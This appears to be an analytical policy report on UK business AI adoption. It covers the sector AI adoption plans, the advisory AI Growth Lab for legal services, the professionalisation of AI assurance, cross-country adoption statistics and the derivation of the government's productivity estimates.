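Kendall wrote in June that each of the eight champions had developed a plan, but the government published only six, including an interim version of the clean energy plan. The financial services plan and Yu's full review of AI in the electricity networks were both due in the summer. The Cabinet Office's *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), updated on 16 November, still had only the interim version of the energy plan and still listed the financial services plan as due "this summer". The delay in finance matters because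 firms there were especially likely to call unclear rules a significant barrier.

The defence plan is less likely to appear. techUK found no evidence in June that one was coming and linked its absence to delays in the Defence Investment Plan. The Cabinet Office's list in November did not mention defence.

An error in the creative industries plan led to the November update. The Cabinet Office said it had corrected figures and brought them into line with ONS methods, but did not identify them in its notice. In the June version, Davies wrote that 51% of creative businesses used AI, compared with 33% of all businesses. Davies also gave rates of 44% for the largest firms and about 24% for the smallest. Those rates are hard to reconcile with an average of 51%, so either they described a different set of firms or some of the numbers were wrong.

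The 33% is also doubtful, since Gallagher's plan, published the same day, put the national figure at 25%. The correction does not weaken Davies's recommendations, which don't depend on the exact rate. But techUK and the government's summaries had repeated the 51%, so the corrected plan is the better source for comparing sectors.

### How the legal services trial works

The advisory AI Growth Lab for legal services helps firms that are unsure what the rules allow. According to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, four public bodies are taking part. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) and the Council for Licensed Conveyancers regulate legal professionals, the Legal Services Board oversees those regulators, and the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law.

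The UK government's *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab* uses conveyancing, the legal work of transferring a property from seller to buyer, as an example of what the lab can do. A conveyancer checks a pack of documents from the seller for problems, such as a statement that nobody has altered the house when the plans show an extension. In the example, a firm has an idea for an AI tool that reads the pack and highlights anything that needs a closer look. The conveyancer then decides whether to ask for more information, warn the buyer or settle a minor inconsistency. Ministers hope such tools will find problems in minutes instead of hours, according to the UK government's *Legal innovation to be supercharged by new AI growth project*.

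In this example, the firm brings a reasonably well-developed tool and two questions it cannot answer alone: how to show users why the tool has highlighted something, and how to assure them that other common problems are absent when it has highlighted none. The second is harder because the conveyancer has no warning to check and may never notice a problem the tool missed.

The regulators discuss the firm's approach, explain how existing rules apply to it, and can give a joint answer. For example, a law firm that wanted to train an AI system on old client files would have to consider both client confidentiality and data protection. If it asked each regulator separately, it could get three answers that are hard to reconcile.

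Participants get no money. The UK government's *AI Growth Lab*, the listing for applicants, also rules out a "safe harbour" (protection from enforcement) and letters of comfort (statements from a regulator that it does not expect to object). A conveyancer who relied on the tool and missed a serious defect would be as responsible as before.

### Why advice differs from relaxing the rules

DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence that ran from October 2025 to January 2026, originally proposed a bolder scheme that would change particular rules for supervised trials. Such schemes are often called regulatory sandboxes. The government also calls the advisory lab a sandbox, although Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications* quotes the Ministry of Justice as saying that the lab "cannot change legislation or create exemptions from the law". How much this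 difference matters to a firm depends on the problem it has.

| The conveyancing firm's problem | Advisory lab | Sandbox that relaxes rules |
|---|---|---|
| It wrongly believes that a rule forbids its tool | Regulators explain that it may go ahead | Regulators could do the same, with no need to relax anything |
| It cannot tell how several regulators' rules fit together | Regulators work out the answer jointly | Regulators could do the same |
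| A rule really does forbid its tool | The firm must change the tool or wait for a new rule | Regulators could lift the rule for a limited trial |

Existing rules already allow a law firm to be built around AI. Garfield.Law uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The SRA authorised it before the lab existed, after agreeing how to monitor the service, and a solicitor remains fully accountable for the work. The firm won approval by talking to one regulator, which suggests that the lab will be most useful where several are involved.

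Ministers still want to relax rules. UK Parliament records show that, three days before the summit, Narayan still described the Growth Lab as a way to test AI products in live markets and use the evidence to reform regulation. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the planned Regulating for Growth Bill would let regulators relax rules temporarily, under strict controls, in any part of the economy. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026) quotes the government as saying that the Bill "is not about deregulation" and would leave consumer and worker protections intact.

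Lifting a rule in a trial could produce better evidence for changing it than discussion would, but clients would bear some of the risk. It would make sense to use the advisory lab first and keep the stronger powers for rules that several firms have shown to be obstacles. The Legal Services Board's approach allows for this, since the Board and the regulators it oversees will consider after the tests whether any rules need to change, according to Legal Futures' *Legal services lead way as government’s first AI Growth Lab*.

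### Applications, participants and other sectors

Applications for the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026) opened on 3 August, when its guidance page went online, and closed on 27 September. Law firms, conveyancers, software companies and public bodies could apply, according to the SRA's *Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services* (2026). The Ministry of Justice planned to choose about a dozen ideas by 30 October. Work was due to start on 2 November and finish by the end of July 2027.

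As of early December, the government does not appear to have published a list of participants or the number of applications. Companies such as Genie AI and Shoosmiths praised the lab at its launch, but this does not mean they won places. Ministers said in June that the scheme would extend to other sectors later in the year. In August the SRA repeated that other sectors would follow, but did not name any.

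A dozen participants are a tiny part of the legal profession, so most firms will benefit only if the regulators publish what they told the participants. They could do this without revealing trade secrets. For example, a note on when a firm may use old client files to train AI would help thousands of firms and need not identify the one that asked.

### Conditions and criticisms

techUK supports the labs but warned that poor design could turn them into another layer of process. It wants them to give real clarity quickly and to concentrate on places where regulation is holding AI back. It also wants them to tackle barriers that affect the whole economy, beyond the narrow rules of one sector. The nine-month timetable does not fit the first of these wishes well, since an AI tool can change a great deal in that time. The regulators could meet techUK halfway by publishing answers as they reach them.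 They are better placed on the wider barriers, because many industries share the question of how to use customers' data.

Researchers at Responsible AI UK had objected to parts of the original proposal. They wanted the government to explain existing rules instead of suspending safeguards, and never to relax laws on matters such as human rights, equality and consumer safety. The advisory lab largely meets these demands. The researchers also warned of "risk washing", which presumably means making a risky product look safe by putting it through an official scheme. The government says that taking part brings no approval or endorsement, but a house buyer who sees a tool advertised as "tested in the AI Growth Lab" may not know that. The regulators should control how participants use the lab's name.

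Another criticism is that regulation is the wrong target. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS submission to AI Growth Lab call for evidence* (2026) argues that even a lab able to relax rules would make AI only "somewhat easier" to develop or adopt, because the largest barriers, such as a lack of skills, are not regulatory. This is fair for the economy as a whole and agrees with DSIT's survey, but it applies less to a scheme for lawyers, who can face disciplinary action if they get the rules wrong.

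Clients mainly need to know whether they can trust the results. The Legal Services Board says its research found consumers open to AI in legal services, provided there are strong safeguards, transparency and accountability. Clients also benefit if the lab works quickly, since slow or expensive conveyancing harms them too. But the lab advises on compliance with the rules, and a tool that complies with all of them can still miss too many problems.

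### Checking a tool before buying it

AI assurance deals with that risk. Suppose a small conveyancing firm is thinking of buying the sales-pack tool. The supplier says the tool finds 95% of serious problems. The firm could test this claim on 200 old sales, 40 of which are known to have had a serious problem.

| Old sales | Number | Highlighted by the tool | Not highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious problem | 40 | 38 | 2 |
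| Without one | 160 | 24 | 136 |

The tool found 38 of the 40 problems, which matches the 95% the supplier promised. But 40 problems are too few to confirm that rate. By the usual statistical standard, a tool that misses about 17% of problems could have got this result by luck. If it had missed 20 out of 400, the plausible upper limit on its miss rate would be about 8%. The 24 false alarms also matter because a conveyancer has to spend time on each one.

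The firm should compare the tool with its own staff, because they also miss problems. The old files are an imperfect basis for this comparison because they record only the problems that somebody eventually found. The firm should also ask where the supplier stores clients' documents, whether it trains other products on them and whether it will repeat the tests after an update. Davies wants an AI toolkit to give creative firms similar questions for suppliers, and there is no reason to limit such a list to one sector.

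Few small firms have 400 suitable files or anyone who can analyse them. An independent assessor could collect files from many firms, test the tool once and give every buyer the results. If 300 firms split the cost of a £30,000 assessment equally, each would pay £100. This is the best argument for a market in assurance, but it holds only if buyers have reason to trust the assessor.

### What the assurance consortium will do in its first year

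Almost anyone can currently offer to assess an AI system. techUK says people come to the work from varied backgrounds, with no established training route or recognised accreditation. DSIT set up the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to help turn the work into a profession. BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs the consortium, which has three tasks for its first year.

One is a voluntary code of ethics, which could require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. The conveyancing firm, for example, would want to know whether the supplier paid for the assessment and could stop the assessor from publishing a bad result. Because the code is voluntary, the least scrupulous assessors can decline to sign it, so it will have little force until large buyers or insurers insist on it.

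The consortium will also write a framework of the skills that assessors need. Someone testing the sales-pack tool would have to understand statistics, data security and enough conveyancing to recognise a serious defect. Few people know all three, so the framework should allow for teams of assessors.

The remaining task is to map what information assessors need from their clients. This may be the hardest one, because clients often do not have the information. The conveyancing firm can provide old files, but only the supplier knows how it tested the tool, and the supplier may have built the tool on a model from another company that keeps its training data secret. A list of requirements will help buyers write access to this information into their contracts. But a small firm has little power to demand access from a large AI company, so standard contract terms that many buyers use would be more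 effective.

techUK leads the group that will advise the consortium on behalf of industry. Its members include companies whose products assessors will examine, which could lead to rules that ask too little of suppliers. They also know what information suppliers can realistically provide, and the group is meant to speak for firms that buy AI as well. Putting more of those buyers on it would reduce the risk.

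The consortium's work is meant to lead to a certification scheme, probably starting with people who audit AI systems. techUK puts the British assurance market at just over £1 billion in 2024 and says it could reach nearly £19 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 30% a year. Certification might help by giving buyers more confidence, but a qualified auditor can vouch only for the version tested. If the supplier later changes the underlying model, the conveyancing firm will need at least some of the tests repeated.

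## Is the UK becoming the G7's fastest adopter of AI?

AI use by British firms has nearly tripled since 2023, but the UK is probably still behind the United States. Nobody can yet show whether it is catching up, partly because ministers have never defined "fastest".

### A goal without a measure

Progress towards the goal could be measured by the share of firms using AI, the growth of that share, or how extensively firms use AI, and a different country could lead on each measure. Among Italian firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI doubled from 8% in 2024 to 16% in 2025, according to the country's statistics office. Italy could have claimed the fastest growth in the G7 even though most of these firms did not use AI.

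As of early December 2026, the government still does not appear to have named a measure, a baseline or a date. It came closest to giving a baseline in its interim response to the AI Champions, where it called UK business adoption "comparable with its European peers". It gave no number, and of the three peers it named (Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium), only Germany is in the G7.

### What the British figures show

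The best series comes from the ONS, which gives businesses a list of AI technologies and counts any firm that uses at least one. Among firms with ten or more employees, the ONS found that the share rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026, an average of roughly 8 percentage points a year. Use varies widely by size and industry:

| Group | Share using AI, June 2026 |
|---|---|
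| 0 to 9 employees | 28% |
| 10 or more employees | 35% |
| 250 or more employees | 49% |
| Information and communication firms | 58% |
| Construction firms | 13% |

Most British businesses have fewer than ten employees, so the rate for all firms must be close to 28%. It was 25% in late December 2025, according to ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026).

The government's survey shows a steeper rise. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that adoption doubled from 16% to 32% between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. The share of firms that thought AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38%. If the ONS measure rose steadily, it grew by only about a third over the same year. Some of the doubling may therefore come from managers counting more tools as AI, such as the assistant built into their office software.

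Both surveys were too early to show whether the June package worked. Interviews for the government survey finished on 21 April, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), and the ONS collected its June figures within three weeks of the summit.

The depth of firms' AI use has changed much less than the share of firms using it. Firms using AI used an average of 1.4 types of AI technology in 2023 and 1.6 in June 2026. Among firms with ten or more employees, only 10% of those using AI described their use as extensive, which is about 3.5% of all firms of that size. In 15% of the firms using AI, more than half the staff used it in their daily work. Large firms often did not know how much their staff used it, and the ONS had only just introduced these questions, so the figures are early indications.

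### How other G7 countries compare

Official figures for the US, Germany, Italy and Canada look lower at first sight. The American figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, as Fortune reported them in December 2026. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, compiles the German and Italian figures, and Statistics Canada runs its own survey.

| Country | Share of firms using AI | Date | Firms covered and use counted |
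|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 35% | June 2026 | 10 or more employees; any listed technology |
| United States | About 25% | Late 2026 | Employers of all sizes; use in the past two weeks |
| Germany | 26% | 2025 | 10 or more employees; any listed technology |
| Italy | 16% | 2025 | As Germany |
| Canada | 12% | Spring 2025 | Employers of all sizes; use in producing goods or services over the past year |

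France had reached 10% in Eurostat's 2024 survey, about half the German rate at the time. Japan has no figure that is closely comparable with the others.

Britain's lead over Germany mostly reflects the different dates of the figures. If UK adoption had risen steadily from 12% to 35%, it would have been about 26% in mid-2025, level with Germany. The lead over the United States also shrinks, because the fairer comparison uses the British figure for firms of all sizes, around 28%. Even these figures aren't fully comparable, since the Census Bureau includes banks and insurers, which the ONS leaves out, and counts only recent use.

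Surveys that ask the same questions in several countries allow a safer comparison. The ONS cites two, and the United States leads the UK by 7 percentage points in both. In one, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 43% of American workers and about 36% of British workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, with lower rates in France, Germany and Italy. The other surveyed senior executives and found that 78% of American firms and 71% of British firms used AI. The UK may well have the second-highest share using AI in the G7, although neither survey establishes where Canada and Japan rank.

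### How the question changes the answer

Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It then widened the question to cover any business function, and the share answering yes rose from roughly one in ten to about one in six. A joinery firm that used a chatbot just to write its adverts would count as a user only under the new wording. The change of wording raised the American rate by about as much as the gap between the United States and Britain in the studies the ONS cites.

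The results of British surveys differ just as much. The UK government's *UK business data survey 2026* (2026) covers AI use only among firms that handle digitised data, which excludes some of the least technical businesses. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports a British Chambers of Commerce survey in which about 94% of respondents were SMEs. The executives' answers come from *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026).

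| Survey | Whose use it measures | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| ONS, December 2025 | Businesses of all sizes | 25% |
| Government AI adoption survey, early 2026 | A representative sample of businesses | 32% |
| ONS, June 2026 | Businesses with 10 or more employees | 35% |
| UK business data survey, 2025 to 2026 | Businesses handling digitised data | 41% |
| British Chambers of Commerce, March 2026 | Mostly SMEs | 54% |
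| *Firm Data on AI* | Businesses whose senior executives replied | 71% |

The ONS attributes the gap between its own figure and the executives' partly to differences in who was asked and what they were asked about. Low estimates tend to count direct use by workers or use in particular business functions, whereas executives consider whether the firm uses AI anywhere. Surveys with more large firms also produce higher rates. None of these figures is wrong, but comparing 71% for Britain with 25% for the US would be meaningless.

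A usable target would specify one definition of use, one minimum firm size and a deadline. It would also require at least some other G7 countries to ask firms the same question. The ONS is discussing measurement with its foreign counterparts and the AI Economics Institute, and plans to settle its priorities by March 2027. It could start sooner by asking a sample of British firms the American question alongside its own.

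### What the Anthropic and Microsoft indexes measure

The UK government also says that Britain ranks in the top 10 to 15 countries for individual AI adoption, citing Anthropic and Microsoft. Both companies use records of how people use their products, so survey wording doesn't affect their rankings. But the rankings are poor evidence about businesses, because a student asking for help with an essay counts as much as an accountant preparing a client's tax return.

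The two indexes also rank countries differently. Microsoft estimated that 44% of working-age people in France used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 39% in Britain and 28% in the United States. Anthropic's index of September 2025 put the United States and Canada above Britain, but it measures only the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Microsoft's figures rely on estimated adjustments for differences in the devices people own and their access to the internet. The indexes are most useful for spotting changes within a country between surveys.

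### Where the £55 billion to £140 billion comes from

Ministers justify the goal with an estimate by OECD economists that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over a decade. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, explain that they multiply three quantities for each sector:

- how much more productive workers become when they use AI on a suitable task, which the economists set at 30% after reviewing experiments
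- the share of the sector's tasks that AI can speed up significantly, from 10% to 30% in the most manual sectors to between 50% and 80% in finance and similar services
- the share of firms that will use AI regularly in their core business

For example, if 60% of a sector's tasks suit AI and 47% of its firms use it, the gain over the decade is 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.47, or about 8.5%. The slow, medium and rapid adoption scenarios are based on the spread of electricity, of computers and the internet, and of mobile phones, respectively.

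DSIT converted these growth rates into pounds. The UK Government's explainer on AI Skills Boost gives the formula and works through the medium scenario. Applying the same formula to the other two reproduces the published range:

| | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra productivity growth a year | 0.39 points | 0.97 points | 1.27 points |
| Total gain by 2034 | 4.0% | 10.1% | 13.5% |
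| Firms using AI in their core business, 2034 | 30% | 47% | 60% |
| The same share in 2030 | 14.7% | 19.2% | 22.2% |
| 2030 share as a proportion of 2034 share | 49% | 41% | 37% |
| Gain in 2030 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| In pounds, on output of £2,840bn | £55bn | £117bn | £140bn |

The range is therefore for output in 2030 alone. Some reports give the date as 2035, perhaps because the OECD's projection covers ten years, but that projection ends in 2034 and would imply larger sums by then.

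The £140 billion is the value of all AI use in the rapid scenario, including £55 billion that would arrive even if adoption were slow, so it doesn't measure what Britain would gain by adopting AI faster than its rivals. The medium scenario assumes both better software and quicker adoption than the slow one, so only the difference between the medium and rapid scenarios isolates the effect of the pace of adoption. That difference is about £23 billion in 2030.

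DSIT's forecast starts from an uncertain estimate that 5% of British firms used AI in their core business in 2024. The OECD economists had no comparable British survey, so they predicted the rate from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. The forecast implies a share of between 7% and 8% in 2026. The share of firms that told the ONS they used AI extensively was 3.5%, about half that. But about 60% of firms using AI told the ONS they used it to improve their operations, and if all of those count, the share is around 21%. Britain could be behind the forecast or ahead of it, depending on which answer is closer to what the economists meant by using AI in a firm's core business.

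The OECD economists' assumptions about the technology now look cautious. They based their estimates on the language models of 2023, with extra software built around them in two scenarios, and AI systems can do far more in late 2026. But a 30% gain in an experiment may not carry over to an ordinary office, where a report finished early can wait a week for approval. Daron Acemoglu, whose method the OECD economists adapted, estimated that AI would add only about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. DSIT calls its own figures highly uncertain.

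The UK government's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025), part of a set of documents on AI skills, says AI could boost the economy by up to £400 billion by 2030, nearly three times DSIT's highest estimate. The figure comes from a report by the consultancy Public First on the UK impact of Google, which sells AI.

### What AI has done for productivity so far

Firms mostly report small gains or none. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year, which is close to the OECD's slow scenario.

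The government's 2026 survey sounds more positive because half of the firms using AI reported higher productivity, though they described the increase as modest. But only 32% of firms used AI, so that half is 16% of all firms, which is closer to the one in ten executives who reported some effect. Ingham reports that 24% of adopters had seen costs fall, 9% had seen them rise and 64% had seen no immediate financial effect.

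In December, Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026) described new research by the British Chambers of Commerce in which firms said AI was saving their staff time. Those savings raise productivity only if firms use the time well.

Studies that compare firms disagree. According to the UK government's *Business data use and productivity study (wave 2)*, the ONS allowed for differences in management when it calculated the 19% productivity advantage that the government cited in support of the Barnsley training fund. That partly answers the objection about well-run firms. But the ONS grouped AI with older technologies such as cloud computing, so the 19% is not an estimate of AI's own effect. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), also using ONS data, found that firms that used AI differed from other firms in size but not in productivity.

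Britain has no good evidence yet that the tripling in AI use has made its firms noticeably more productive. But it is too early to conclude that AI does little for productivity. Most of the evidence so far covers years when firms were experimenting with weaker tools, and firms often need time to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology.

### Whether adoption is the right problem

Many people who advise or represent British businesses think the country should worry less about how many firms use AI. In November 2026 the British Chambers of Commerce published a collection of essays called *How the UK can become an AI Adoption Superpower*. One essay, by Ameen, who led the Skills England study of training, is titled "Britain's AI problem is not adoption. It is capability". In another, Raoul Ruparel of Boston Consulting Group calls for "depth over speed". Catherine Wilks of the accountancy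 firm BDO wants companies to judge AI projects against their business objectives and stop counting experiments.

CBI and Oliver Wyman's *The Adoption Decade* (2026) still supports the goal of Britain adopting AI fastest, but treats execution as the weak point. Boston Consulting Group (2026) argues that the government should aim for the right kind of adoption, because new technology spreads too slowly from Britain's best firms to its less productive ones. Several of these organisations sell advice on this problem, so they stand to gain from this diagnosis.

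Official evidence gives them some support. The UK government says the best-managed firms are about ten times as likely to adopt AI, and ONS analysis also links stronger management to the use of advanced technology. These are correlations, but good management could plausibly help firms adopt AI, because a manager who already measures how long each job takes can see where a tool might help and whether it did. Even among firms already using AI, 67% named limited skills, expertise or understanding of its uses as a barrier in the government's 2026 survey.

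Estimates of the skills problem depend on survey wording as much as estimates of adoption do. When the ONS asked what had prevented or delayed adoption in the previous three months, 41% of firms with ten or more employees said nothing had. Firms with 100 to 249 employees were the most likely to cite a lack of expertise, at about 18%. Many managers presumably want their staff to know more about AI but have not delayed adoption for that reason. Around 62% of firms that lack expertise are training or retraining staff. But more than half the workforce has had some AI training in only 11% of all firms with ten or more employees.

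Capability and adoption are largely compatible goals, because a firm has to start using AI before it can use it well. But a target that rewards only the first step is risky. Britain has roughly 270,000 businesses with ten or more employees. If 19,000 more of them tried a chatbot, the ONS adoption rate would rise by 7 points, as much as the American lead in the surveys of workers and executives, but national output would barely change.
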